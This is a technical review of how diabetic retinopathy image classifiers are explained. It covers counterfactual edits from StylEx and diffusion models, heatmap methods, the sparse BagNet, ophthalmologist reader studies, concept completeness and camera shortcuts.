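StylEx, a method from Google, is designed to change one visible property of an image at a time. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues applied it in *Explaining in Style* (2021) to several kinds of image, including fundus photographs that a classifier checked for diabetic macular edema.

The generator in StylEx has many settings, each of which may control something visible, such as the size of an animal's pupils. A program changes one setting at a time and measures the mean change in the classifier's score over many images. It keeps the setting with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose scores changed substantially, and repeats the search on the rest. Lang and colleagues describe the mean change as an estimate of an average causal effect. But this is the effect of changing a generator setting, and one setting could change both exudates and the colour of the retina.

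Changing up to ten of the generator's settings reversed the classifier's decision for 100% of the retinal images. With a generator trained without the classifier, the rate was 0%, because that generator drew only healthy retinas. An unchanged grade can therefore mean that the generator failed to draw the lesion, even if the classifier would have responded to it.

Lang and colleagues report that the most influential retinal settings matched known signs of disease, but they tested whether people could recognise and distinguish the changes only on images of faces, leaves, cats and dogs, not on retinal images. In a follow-up that included fundus photographs, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel of technical, medical and social experts examined each change.

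Editing an image shows what changes the classifier's output, which may differ from what would change the true diagnosis. For example, if edema is more common in training images with a particular camera's colour tint, adding that tint to an image could raise the score even though the eye is no more diseased.

### Editing photographs with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images. During training, a program adds noise to real images in 1,000 steps, and a network learns to reverse each step. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to edit retinal images. The method adds noise to an image until halfway through the 1,000 steps, then removes it gradually while a classifier steers the result towards another diagnosis.

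At each step, the program estimates the clean image and shifts it in a direction proportional to

λ_c · g/|g| − λ_d · d/|d|

- *g* is the gradient of the log probability of the target diagnosis, the direction of pixel changes that raises it fastest.
- *d* is the gradient of the distance from the original photograph, so subtracting it keeps the image close to the original.
- |*g*| and |*d*| are the lengths of these gradients. Dividing by them gives both directions a length of 1.
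- λ_c and λ_d set the strength of the two pulls.

The results depended heavily on the classifier. A classifier trained in the usual way may change its answer after pixel changes too small for people to see. An adversarially robust classifier is also trained on such changes and learns to keep the same answer. Its gradients therefore tend to point towards visible signs of disease.

| | Plain classifier | Robust classifier |
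|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, grades 0–1 against 2–4 | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.4% |
| Lesions added to healthy eyes | None, or few and faint | Clear, resembling microaneurysms and hemorrhages |
| Lesions removed from diseased eyes | Largely removed | Removed to a similar extent |

About 10% of the test photographs are grades 2 to 4. If both accuracy figures refer to the whole test set, the robust classifier, which produced the clearer lesions, found about 55% of the diseased eyes, while the plain one found about 66%.

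Ilanchezian and colleagues combined the two classifiers by restricting the robust classifier's gradient to within 30 degrees of the plain classifier's. The resulting lesions were almost as clear as those from the robust classifier alone, and the image changes should still raise the plain classifier's probability for the target diagnosis. But the visible lesions depend heavily on the robust classifier, so they may show a change that is enough to alter the plain classifier's prediction, but not the smallest such change.

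Adding disease changed the classifier's output more reliably than removing it. At the chosen setting of λ_d = 0.5, the output stayed the same for 1 of 73 healthy eyes and 14 of 100 diseased ones. Lowering λ_d to 0.3 reduced these failures to 0 and 6. At 0.2, the lesions mostly disappeared, but the blood vessels also changed considerably. Because "healthy" included grade 1, an edited eye could keep a few microaneurysms and still count as a success.

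### What the edits showed about each grade

When the classifier covered all five grades, some edits closely followed the international scale. One edit from grade 2 to grade 1 removed the exudates and added a single microaneurysm. Another edit, toward a higher grade, added more exudates and enlarged an existing one.

Edits towards grades 3 and 4 usually added only a few scattered hemorrhages, and the classifier gave the target grade a probability below 0.25. For grades 0 to 2, this probability was between 0.85 and 1. Grades 3 and 4 each made up only about 0.5% of the classifier's training photographs. The researchers added diseased photographs from other collections when training the diffusion model, but this did not solve the problem.

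Bleeding into the vitreous never appeared in the edits. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may not have used it. The diffusion model may also have been unable to draw it. The edits therefore provide little evidence about whether the classifiers rely on the signs that define grade 4.

Microaneurysms are also hard to judge because the photographs were only 224 pixels wide. At that width, the small red dots in the edits that resemble microaneurysms could equally be dot hemorrhages.

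### What human readers made of the edited images

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to identify the edited image in sets of two real images and one edited one. They were right 36.3% of the time with the diffusion model's fundus images, close to the 33% expected by guessing. An older method changes pixels using a classifier's gradients, without a separate generator. The ophthalmologists identified its images 90.4% of the time, partly because it covered lesions with artificial-looking vessels.

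In 2025, Ilanchezian and colleagues also tested whether the edits were medically meaningful. Five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 edited photographs showed retinopathy of at least grade 2. They agreed with the intended answer for 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones. The edited images were a favourable selection, because more than five readers in the first test had mistaken each one for real. The sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable difference between real and edited images.

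These results show that many edits look like disease to an ophthalmologist, but not which lesion changed the classifier's answer, since each edit could change several lesions and the vessels at once.

Ilanchezian and colleagues also edited optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Edits towards macular edema added fluid-filled cavities, and edits towards drusen added bumps beneath the retina. Ophthalmologists spotted the edited scans more often than chance in every category, and 66.7% of the time when the edit was meant to make a diseased retina look normal. These edits often filled the cavities with suitable texture but left the retina too thick. The classifier may have relied on texture rather than thickness, or the diffusion model may have been unable to reshape the retina.

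### Lesions that come from the generator

A generator learns which lesions usually occur together. If a classifier uses only hemorrhages, its gradient may lead the generator to add them. The generator may then add exudates too, because most of its training images with many hemorrhages also had exudates. The edited image would suggest that the classifier uses both.

Removal has a similar problem. Noise added up to the halfway point can erase a lesion as small as a microaneurysm, and the diffusion model may fill the gap with healthy retina without guidance from the classifier. This could help explain why the plain classifier removed lesions well but added them poorly.

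A researcher can check for both problems by repeating each edit with λ_c set to zero, which removes the classifier's influence. Any lesion that still appears or disappears comes from the generator. A second control uses a classifier trained on randomly shuffled grades, which has learned nothing reliable about disease. If edits guided by this classifier also contain exudates, finding exudates in the main experiment is little evidence about the real classifier.

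A generator trained together with the classifier can learn to change the classifier's output through patterns that people can't see. Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, avoided this by training the generator without the classifier. The generator learned to convert photographs with macular edema into photographs without it, and vice versa. The classifier then scored the converted photographs, and repeated conversions moved its predictions further towards the opposite diagnosis.

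This makes a hidden signal tailored to that classifier unlikely. But both networks learned from the same photographs and diagnoses, so they could still share an accidental pattern in the data. A generator trained separately, without the classifier, may also fail to draw the disease at all, as the StylEx result shows.

### Traces of the edit

Painted areas can be smoother than the rest of the retina, and a grading model may respond to the smoothness. Readers of the diffusion images spotted edits towards "healthy" more easily than edits towards disease, which Ilanchezian and colleagues attribute partly to smoothing where lesions had been.

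The equal-area control only works if the healthy patch resembles the lesion area in ways that affect the painting, so the two should match in shape, distance from the fovea and number of vessels crossed. Painting over a vessel leaves a gap or a blurred segment, so a control patch in a vessel-free area would understate the damage from painting alone.

Diffusion models usually redraw the whole photograph, including areas far from the lesion. A fair test therefore compares two redrawn versions, one with the lesion and one without. Comparing the edited version with the original would also attribute the effects of small background changes to the lesion.

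Grading the edited images with an independently trained model is another way to check for hidden signals. However, that model might rely on different lesions, so its grades can't replace those of the model under study.

### Several changes in one edit

Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that edits towards macular edema both added hard exudates and brightened the fovea, so the classifier's response can't show how much each change contributed.

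The presence of exudates alone predicted edema with an AUC of 74.1%, and average colours around the fovea alone reached 76.3%. Together the two signs reached 82.2%, close to the original network's 84.7%. Both signs therefore help predict edema, but this does not prove that the network used both.

Separating the changes requires editing each one alone and then both together. Take again an eye with two findings that are each sufficient for grade 3, prominent IRMA and numerous hemorrhages:

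| Edit | Probability of grade 3 or higher |
|---|---|
| Equal areas of healthy retina painted over | 0.90 |
| Hemorrhages painted over | 0.85 |
| IRMA painted over | 0.80 |
| Both painted over | 0.20 |

Removing either lesion alone lowers the probability by at most 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.70. The repeated inpainting used by González-Gonzalo and colleagues can reveal cases like this, where one lesion keeps the probability high after the other is removed, although it doesn't record the effect of each lesion type separately.

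Lesion outlines make it possible to edit one lesion type at a time, but their quality limits the test. Painting over FGADR's cluster outlines would also remove healthy retina and perhaps lesions of another type. IDRiD's separate outlines are more suitable. If the effect varied between eyes as much as in the first example, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, IDRiD's 80 photographs with hemorrhages would give a standard error of about 0.04 for the mean effect. FGADR's 49 photographs with neovascularization would give a standard error of about 0.06, but new vessels often lie among normal ones, so it would be much harder to paint over them without damaging the normal vessels.

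## Do heatmaps fall on the lesions, and do they help clinicians?

A heatmap colours each part of a photograph according to how much it contributed to a model's output. Heatmaps have become the usual way to illustrate a retinopathy model's decision because they need neither lesion labels nor edited images. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) observes that earlier studies typically showed a few maps from a single method and treated bright spots in the expected places as a reason to trust the model.

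### How a heatmap assigns importance to pixels

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, whereas TCAV uses the gradient with respect to the activations. A pixel is bright if a small change in its value would change the output a lot. These maps look scattered, because the gradient can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added.

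The gradient can be zero at a lesion that matters. Suppose a model's output depends on two pixels, *h* on a hemorrhage and *e* on a hard exudate, where 1 means a clear lesion and 0 means none:

s = min(h + e, 1)

An eye with both lesions has an output of 1. A slightly fainter hemorrhage would not change the output, so the gradient is zero for both pixels and the map is blank.

Integrated gradients, another common method, instead averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph:

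Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂s/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

- *Rᵢ* is the importance of pixel *i*.
- *xᵢ* is its value in the photograph and *bᵢ* its value in the blank image.
- ∂*s*/∂*xᵢ* is how fast the output rises with that pixel.

In the example, the output rises along the first half of the path and then stays at 1. Each pixel's average gradient is therefore 0.5, and so is its importance.

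Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel of a layer inside the network, uses the averages as weights to add up the channels, and replaces negative results with zero (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*). The map has only as many cells as the layer, so it is coarse. Guided Backprop produces much finer maps by working back from the output to the pixels and passing on only positive signals at each step.

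### How well heatmaps match marked lesions

Van Craenendonck and colleagues trained three standard networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) on 68,074 EyePACS photographs and applied ten heatmap methods to each. They compared the maps with the lesion outlines in IDRiD, using 54 photographs for the main comparison and 27 to check the best performer.

Their score divides each photograph into a 10 × 10 grid. They add up the lesion pixels in each cell, counting a microaneurysm pixel 47 times as much as a hemorrhage pixel because microaneurysms cover so little of the retina. They then take the 15 cells with the highest lesion totals and the 15 brightest cells on the heatmap:

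score = number of cells in both sets / 15

(If lesions occupy fewer than 15 cells, the divisor is the number of cells with lesions.)

The 30 combinations scored between 0.21 and 0.51. VGG16 with Grad-CAM scored highest, and it scored 0.48 on the other 27 photographs. All the combinations significantly beat a random map, which would score 0.15 on average. However, a random map puts some cells in the black corners of the image. If the retina is a circle that fills the square, it covers 79% of the area, and choosing cells at random within it would score about 0.19, only slightly below the weakest combinations.

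Scores for individual lesion types were lower. The best combination for microaneurysms scored 0.42, and the best for soft exudates scored 0.29. In one of the two worst cases for the winning combination, the heatmap gave no importance to a large hemorrhage.

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, compared 14 methods pixel by pixel on all 81 annotated IDRiD photographs. Their networks only had to separate grade 0 from grades 1 to 4. For each design, they trained five networks and averaged the five maps. They measured the mismatch with the outlines as

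D = 1 − 2 Σ RᵢSᵢ / (Σ Rᵢ² + Σ Sᵢ²)

where *Rᵢ* is the heatmap's value at pixel *i*, between 0 and 1, and *Sᵢ* is 1 inside a lesion and 0 elsewhere. If lesions cover 100 pixels and a map marks 200 pixels at full strength, 60 of them on lesions, the mismatch is 1 − 120/300 = 0.6. A perfect map would have a mismatch of 0.

Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad matched the lesions significantly better than the other 12 methods, though the best method depended on the design of the network. These are best-case results, because Ayhan and colleagues adjusted how much of the image each method highlighted to match the lesion outlines as closely as possible.

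A later comparison, *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers 16 networks but only five photographs per grade. It keeps the brightest 10% of each map and measures how much of the lesion area falls within that region. At grade 1, the best network's maps covered 51% of the lesion area, compared with 10% expected by chance. At grade 4, the highest coverage was 28%.

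Zhang and colleagues also report Dice coefficients, which measure overlap on a scale where 1 is perfect. The grade 1 maps that covered 51% of the lesion area scored only 0.025. Each map had to mark 10% of the image, and these figures together imply that lesions filled about 0.25% of the photographs. Even a map that covered every lesion would therefore have scored only about 0.05.

The ranking of heatmap methods depends partly on the score used to compare them. Van Craenendonck and colleagues consider pixel-based scores unfair for comparing Grad-CAM, which marks broad areas, with integrated gradients, which marks single pixels. Their grid-based score avoids this problem, but in their 448-pixel-wide photographs each cell covers about 2,000 pixels and a typical microaneurysm about 12. A bright cell can therefore count as a match for a microaneurysm even if the network responded to something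 else in the cell.

### What a match with a lesion leaves open

A heatmap shows where in the image the model found evidence, but not which features it detected there. A network may treat microaneurysms and dot hemorrhages alike, as small red spots, and its heatmap would still fall on both. The network may also respond only to sharp local contrast, which most lesions have. One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the heatmap again. If the new heatmap still falls on the lesions, the overlap is little evidence of what the network learned.

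A match between the heatmap and a lesion also doesn't show that the model needed the lesion. In the two-pixel example, integrated gradients gives the hemorrhage and the exudate 0.5 each. The map correctly shows that both lesions support the output, but a doctor could easily conclude that removing one would halve the output, when it would stay at 1.

Ayhan and colleagues show a real eye with hemorrhages, a microaneurysm and a soft exudate, which all five ResNet50 networks correctly classed as diseased. Two networks' maps highlighted all three types of lesion. The other three maps left out the soft exudate, and one of these also left out the nearby hemorrhages. Networks with the same design and similar accuracy can therefore reach the same answer with different lesions highlighted. A soft exudate was evidently not necessary for that answer in general, but the maps can't show whether the two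 networks that highlighted it would have changed their answer without it.

A poor match between a heatmap and the outlined lesions is also ambiguous, because the outlines are incomplete. IDRiD has no outlines for venous beading, IRMA or neovascularization, so a network that used these signs would score lower. Annotators also miss lesions. In the same eye, the networks highlighted two hemorrhages that nobody had outlined.

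Masking the pixels that a heatmap highlights tests whether the output depends on them, but the mask itself can also change the output. Zhang and colleagues masked pixels in order of brightness and averaged the fall in the probability of the original grade. The largest average fall they report, 0.91 for VGG16, was for healthy eyes, which have no lesions to mask. The networks may have treated the masked areas as signs of disease.

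### How the sparse BagNet works

All of these methods try to reconstruct a finished network's reasoning. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, instead built a network that has to compute its heatmap in order to make a decision. They adapted BagNet, an existing design that looks at an image only through small patches:

1. The network takes patches of 33 × 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. A photograph 512 pixels wide has about 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them.
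2. It computes a list of features for each patch without information from the rest of the image.
3. A weighted sum turns the features into one number per class, the evidence that the patch provides for that class.
4. The average evidence over all patches is the score for the class.
5. The standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

Aᵢⱼ = Σ w_d Fᵢⱼ,d

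score = (1/N²) Σ Aᵢⱼ

where *Fᵢⱼ,d* is feature *d* of the patch in row *i* and column *j*, *w_d* is the weight of that feature for the class, *Aᵢⱼ* is the patch's evidence, and *N*² is the number of patches. The original BagNet averages the features first and applies the weights afterwards. Both operations are sums, so reversing their order leaves the score unchanged, but it produces a map of the evidence along the way.

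Most patches in an ordinary BagNet provide a little evidence for or against disease, which makes its map cluttered. Djoumessi and colleagues therefore trained theirs to minimise

penalty for the grade + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

where the sum covers the evidence for every class. Each unit of evidence adds λ to the total, however little evidence the patch already has. Non-zero evidence is therefore worth keeping only if it improves the grading by more than it costs, and most of the map falls to zero.

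Suppose a small version of the model has 100 patches. Three provide evidence of 60, 40 and 20 for retinopathy and the rest provide none, so the retinopathy score is the average, 120/100 = 1.2. If the score for "healthy" is 0.2, the probability of retinopathy is 73%. Setting the strongest patch's evidence to zero lowers the score to 0.6 and the probability to 60%. That patch's contribution is a term in the sum, so there is no need to estimate its importance.

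Removing a small lesion from the photograph would change about 16 patches, because the patches overlap. The edit can't affect the rest of the map, so its result is much easier to predict than in an ordinary network.

### Its accuracy and its match with lesions

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly when the network just had to detect disease. In the 2023 study, the network separated grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4 with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for ResNet-50, mainly because it missed more diseased eyes. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, 2025) then trained it on 34,350 photographs for the harder task of separating grade 0 from all the others. On 6,956 test photographs, the sparse BagNet was 90.6% accurate and found 70.9% of the diseased eyes, while ResNet-50 was 91.4% accurate and found 76.5%.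 On ten other datasets, the sparse BagNet's accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 97.3%.

The penalty improved the match with lesions. On 15 photographs annotated by an ophthalmologist in 2023, the share of patches with positive evidence that contained a lesion rose from 22% without the penalty to 79% with it. The ophthalmologist later re-examined the apparent mistakes and judged that almost all of them probably contained lesions she had missed. She may have been more inclined to see lesions there because she was reviewing patches the network had picked out.

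In 2025, three ophthalmologists marked lesions in 65 photographs graded 1 or 2. Djoumessi and colleagues drew boxes around the patches with the most evidence and counted how many contained a marked lesion. For comparison, they drew boxes from Guided Backprop maps of ResNet-50.

| Photographs | Sparse BagNet | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (the 65 above) | 0.941 | 0.656 |
| DDR | 0.965 | 0.249 |
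| DIARETDB1 | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| FGADR | 0.872 | 0.336 |
| IDRiD | 0.804 | 0.140 |
| E-Ophtha | 0.656 | 0.030 |

(The paper also gives 0.960 for the first figure. E-Ophtha has outlines only for microaneurysms and exudates, which probably explains the low scores there.)

The lead over Guided Backprop may be exaggerated. Even boxes placed at random would hit some of the lesions in DIARETDB1, so a score of exactly zero suggests a problem with how the boxes were placed. Guided Backprop also did well on IDRiD in Ayhan and colleagues' comparison.

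The precision was 0.970 for grade 2 but only 0.783 for grade 1, where there are fewer lesions to hit. The boxes are also fairly large. At 512 pixels, each is about 0.8 millimetres wide, at least six times the width of a microaneurysm, and a lesion anywhere inside it counts as a hit. Djoumessi and colleagues did not measure how many lesions the boxes missed, because they had not trained the network to find every lesion.

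### What the map leaves unnamed

The evidence map is faithful about location, but the network's processing within each patch is as opaque as in any other network. A patch may contain a microaneurysm, a piece of vessel and some background colour, and the map gives a single number for all of them, which measures the evidence for a grade rather than for a lesion.

Some of the patches with strong evidence for retinopathy contained drusen, which are not a sign of diabetic damage. The network may have mistaken them for exudates, or may have learned that any bright spot makes disease more likely. Two clinicians reviewed 30 eyes that the network had wrongly classed as diseased. Many of the boxes contained a microaneurysm or an exudate. Others contained something else, and the clinicians could not always agree on what it was. In one eye, one saw crystals floating in the vitreous and the other suspected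 a recent steroid injection.

The sparse BagNet had a larger weakness in severe disease. With five grades, it was 85.0% accurate overall, close to ResNet-50's 86.2%, but it did not recognise any grade 3 eyes. It assigned 95% of them, and 70% of grade 4 eyes, to grade 2. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the design is unsuited to the larger lesions in these grades. Patch size can't be the whole explanation, because the version without the sparsity penalty used the same patches and recognised 52% of grade 3 eyes. The penalty probably suppressed evidence for these rare grades.

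The averaging step also conflicts with the grading scale. If each hemorrhage contributes the same evidence for grade 3, the score depends on the total number of hemorrhages and not on how many quadrants contain them. In the two-eye example, the eye with 95 hemorrhages would score higher for grade 3 than the eye with 93, although only the latter meets the criterion. A network could avoid this by averaging the evidence in each quadrant separately and combining the four results.

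### Six ophthalmologists with and without the map

Djoumessi and colleagues also tested whether the boxes help clinicians. Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience decided whether eyes showed any retinopathy. They did this without AI, with the network's answer and confidence, and with the answer, confidence and up to 12 boxes. Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each from grades 0, 1 and 2. The network was wrong about exactly five of every 20, so it was 75% accurate by design.

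| | No AI | Network's answer | Answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, grade 0 | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, grade 1 | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, grade 2 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

(The figures for grade 2 follow from the other three rows.)

Most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the network's answer. Adding the boxes raised overall accuracy by 2.8 points, or 10 of 360 decisions, which could easily be chance. The boxes seemed most useful at grade 1, where they added 11.7 points, but this was not statistically significant either (p = 0.13). A reader who copied the network every time would have scored 75%, about the same as the ophthalmologists who saw its answer.

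The boxes had a clearer effect on speed. Readers were significantly faster with them than in either of the other tasks, by about four seconds per photograph. If all the readers did the tasks in the same order, practice could explain some of this gain. The readers' confidence in their decisions did not change significantly.

On photographs that the network had misclassified, the readers' accuracy was not significantly different with or without its help. But each task had only 15 such photographs, or 90 decisions by the six readers. With accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for a difference between two tasks is about 15 percentage points, so the study could have missed substantial harm from wrong advice.

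Three of the six readers were authors of the study and had marked lesions to evaluate the network. Two thirds of the eyes were diseased, far more than in a screening clinic, and the selection included many difficult cases. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply directly to routine screening.

The benefit may not depend on the boxes being faithful. A separate lesion detector might direct a reader to the same microaneurysms just as quickly, even if it had no connection to the network's answer. Researchers could test whether faithfulness matters by giving readers the same answers with boxes from the evidence map, from a separate detector, or placed at random. Photographs the network got wrong would be the most informative, because faithful boxes should help a reader notice that the evidence is weak.

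### Heatmaps and false alarms

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) gave readers a model's predicted grades together with heatmaps from integrated gradients. According to the summary by Van Craenendonck and colleagues, this made diagnoses more accurate for eyes with moderate or worse disease. But for healthy eyes, the heatmaps could lead readers to report disease that was not there, an effect that faded as they gained experience.

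One possible reason is that many heatmap programs scale the colours to the brightest pixel in each map, so even a healthy eye shows some bright spots. The sparse BagNet is less prone to this. In the 2023 study, 99% of the non-zero values in its maps of healthy eyes counted against disease. The boxes still appeared on healthy eyes that the network had misclassified. In the 2025 study, ophthalmologists did slightly worse on healthy eyes when they saw the boxes than when they saw the answer alone, but the difference was only three decisions out of 120 and may be due to chance.

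### Testing named lesions with readers

The ophthalmologists in the 2025 study saw unlabeled boxes, and Storås and Sundgaard left it to future work to have ophthalmologists evaluate their lesion concepts. Neither study shows whether naming hemorrhages helps a doctor more than drawing a box around them.

A reader study could separate the two by showing all the doctors the same predicted grades and varying only the explanation: none, boxes, boxes with the predicted lesion names, or boxes with deliberately wrong names. If wrong names made no difference, the doctors would probably be relying on the boxes or their own eyes. The study would also need enough misgraded eyes to show whether a plausible lesion name makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong grade.

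## Do grading models use signs that are not on the lesion list?

A list of lesions can explain a grade only if it includes the signs the model used. *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading* warns that a network trained only on photographs and grades may learn features that specialists ignore or don't know about. TCAV can't find such features, because it scores only the concepts a researcher supplies. If a model grades partly from the colour tint of one camera, TCAV scores for six lesions won't reveal it.

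### Measuring whether a list is complete

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a model's accuracy a list of concepts can recover. They start from a trained network and a direction in its activations for each concept, such as a CAV:

1. At each position in the layer's grid, they measure how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction, and set low values to zero. The results are the concept scores.
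2. A small additional network turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations.
3. The rest of the original network computes its answer from these rebuilt activations.
4. They train only the small network, so that the final answers are as accurate as possible.

The completeness score is

η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_m − A_r)

- *A_m* is the accuracy of the original model.
- *A_c* is the highest accuracy it can reach from the concept scores alone.
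- *A_r* is the accuracy of random guessing.

Suppose five grades are equally common, so guessing is right 20% of the time, and a grading model is right 80% of the time. If the scores for six lesions give an accuracy of 65%, their completeness is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75. If adding laser scars as a seventh concept raises the accuracy to 74%, completeness rises to 0.9. The first result would show that the six lesion scores miss something, but the cause could be either an unlisted sign or inaccurate lesion directions.

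One missing concept can make a big difference. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the answer is "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept has an independent 50% chance of being present. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the answer, so a list missing one concept has a completeness of 0. A missing concept matters less on the retinopathy scale, because several of its criteria are sufficient on their own.

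Yeh and colleagues warn that even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be far from enough to explain a model's predictions. Neither of the two studies that compared lesions grade by grade appears to have measured completeness. The accuracy gap between bottlenecks and unconstrained models can't replace this measurement, because a bottleneck is a different network, trained separately.

A completeness of 1 is also limited evidence, because the score compares predictions with the true grades, not the model's own. If the model and the version rebuilt from lesions each grade 80 of 100 eyes correctly, completeness is 1, but they could disagree on as many as 40 eyes. Measuring how often they agree would be a better test of what the model used. With agreement on 60 eyes and chance agreement of 20%, the agreement score would be (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. Leakage can also inflate either score.

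Yeh and colleagues also divide the completeness score among the concepts with a method called ConceptSHAP. It adds the concepts to the list one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each concept raises the score. If hemorrhages alone score 0.5, exudates alone score 0.4 and both together score 0.6, hemorrhages add 0.5 when they come first and 0.2 when they come second, for an average of 0.35. Exudates average 0.25. But exudates could receive this share even if the model ignores them, because their presence can help predict which eyes have hemorrhages.

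### What else a retinal photograph reveals

Retinal photographs contain information about more than retinopathy. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to estimate risk factors for heart disease, including age and sex. Google's 2023 follow-up to StylEx, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used similar classifiers, trained on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure. It included only tasks on which a classifier reached an AUC of roughly 80% or more.

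*Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification* (2026) is a pilot study of people with type 2 diabetes. Its networks could partly identify kidney abnormalities from fundus photographs but classified long-term blood sugar poorly. Masking the blood vessels reduced performance most, but vessels run through much of the retina, so masking them may also hide lesions.

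Other networks predict disease that has not yet appeared, as in *Predicting Risk of Developing Diabetic Retinopathy using Deep Learning*. These networks could be using early changes in the vessels or signs of age and other risk factors, but they could also be using microaneurysms that the human graders missed, which are already on the lesion list. Predicting future retinopathy successfully therefore doesn't prove that a photograph contains useful signs beyond the listed lesions.

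A grading model doesn't necessarily use all the information available to it. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* reports that RETFound's heatmaps highlighted hard exudates and hemorrhages when the model was adapted to retinopathy, but anatomical structures when it was adapted to diseases elsewhere in the body. This suggests that a network can use different information for different tasks, although a heatmap can't show that the model needed what it highlights.

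A researcher could test whether a grading model uses age by comparing its scores for older and younger patients with the same grade and similar annotated lesions. A difference might still come from drusen or a cloudy lens, which are both more common in older eyes.

### Cameras, clinics and image quality

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the grade in a dataset without being a sign of the disease. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) describes how the camera can become a shortcut, because different cameras produce different hues. Suppose a hospital contributes 1,000 photographs, 900 showing diseased eyes, and a screening clinic with a different camera contributes another 1,000, 100 showing diseased eyes. A network that identified only the camera would be right 90% of the time. If both sites then used the hospital's camera, the network would classify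 every eye as diseased and be right half the time.

Something similar may have happened with FIVES, a public dataset that *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* uses to separate healthy eyes from eyes with retinopathy or glaucoma. The visible circle of retina had a radius of about 990–996 pixels in most photographs of healthy eyes and about 975–985 in those of diseased eyes, probably because of differences in photography or processing. Cropping all the photographs to the area they had in common lowered RETFound's accuracy from 92.7% to 80.6% and that of three other networks by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

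Painting over detected lesions in the cropped photographs had a much smaller effect, reducing the share of retinopathy eyes that RETFound recognised from 83.8% to 83.1%. Cropping may have removed some useful retina along with the edge, so the shortcut may not explain the whole loss. Still, tests of six lesions would have missed any reliance on the size of the circle.

Several studies have instead measured how well models work on new cameras or datasets. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on EyePACS photographs from one camera brand and tested it on four others. *From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) trained classifiers on Canon photographs and tested them on Nikon ones, using a Brazilian dataset of 8,524 patients. The classifiers used features from RETFound-Green, a smaller retinal foundation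 model with fixed weights. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience* (Kazmi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks on EyePACS to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, then tested them on nine other datasets.

In the table, kappa measures agreement with the human grades. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large grading errors more than small ones.

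| Study and model | Measure | Familiar source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Kappa, five grades | 0.877 | 0.737 to 0.811 |
| Tang, boosted trees | Kappa, five grades | 0.692 | 0.527 |
| Tang, support vector machine | Kappa, five grades | 0.635 | 0.705 |
| Tang, logistic regression | AUC, retinopathy or none | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| Kazmi and colleagues, MobileNetV2 | Accuracy, two classes | 85.5% | 78% on average |
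| Kazmi and colleagues, CvT | Accuracy, two classes | 90.8% | 87% on average |

These losses don't show that the models had learned to associate a camera with a grade. Yang and colleagues trained on a single brand, as did Tang, so the brand could not have predicted the grade in their training data. The models may have relied on lesions that a new camera made harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues suggest that a change in sharpness could make hard exudates resemble drusen, and that a change in colour could make dust look like a small hemorrhage. Without changing the grading model, they trained another network to make photographs from each new brand look like those from the original. The conversion raised kappa by 0.008 to 0.044 for three brands and lowered it by 0.003 for the fourth.

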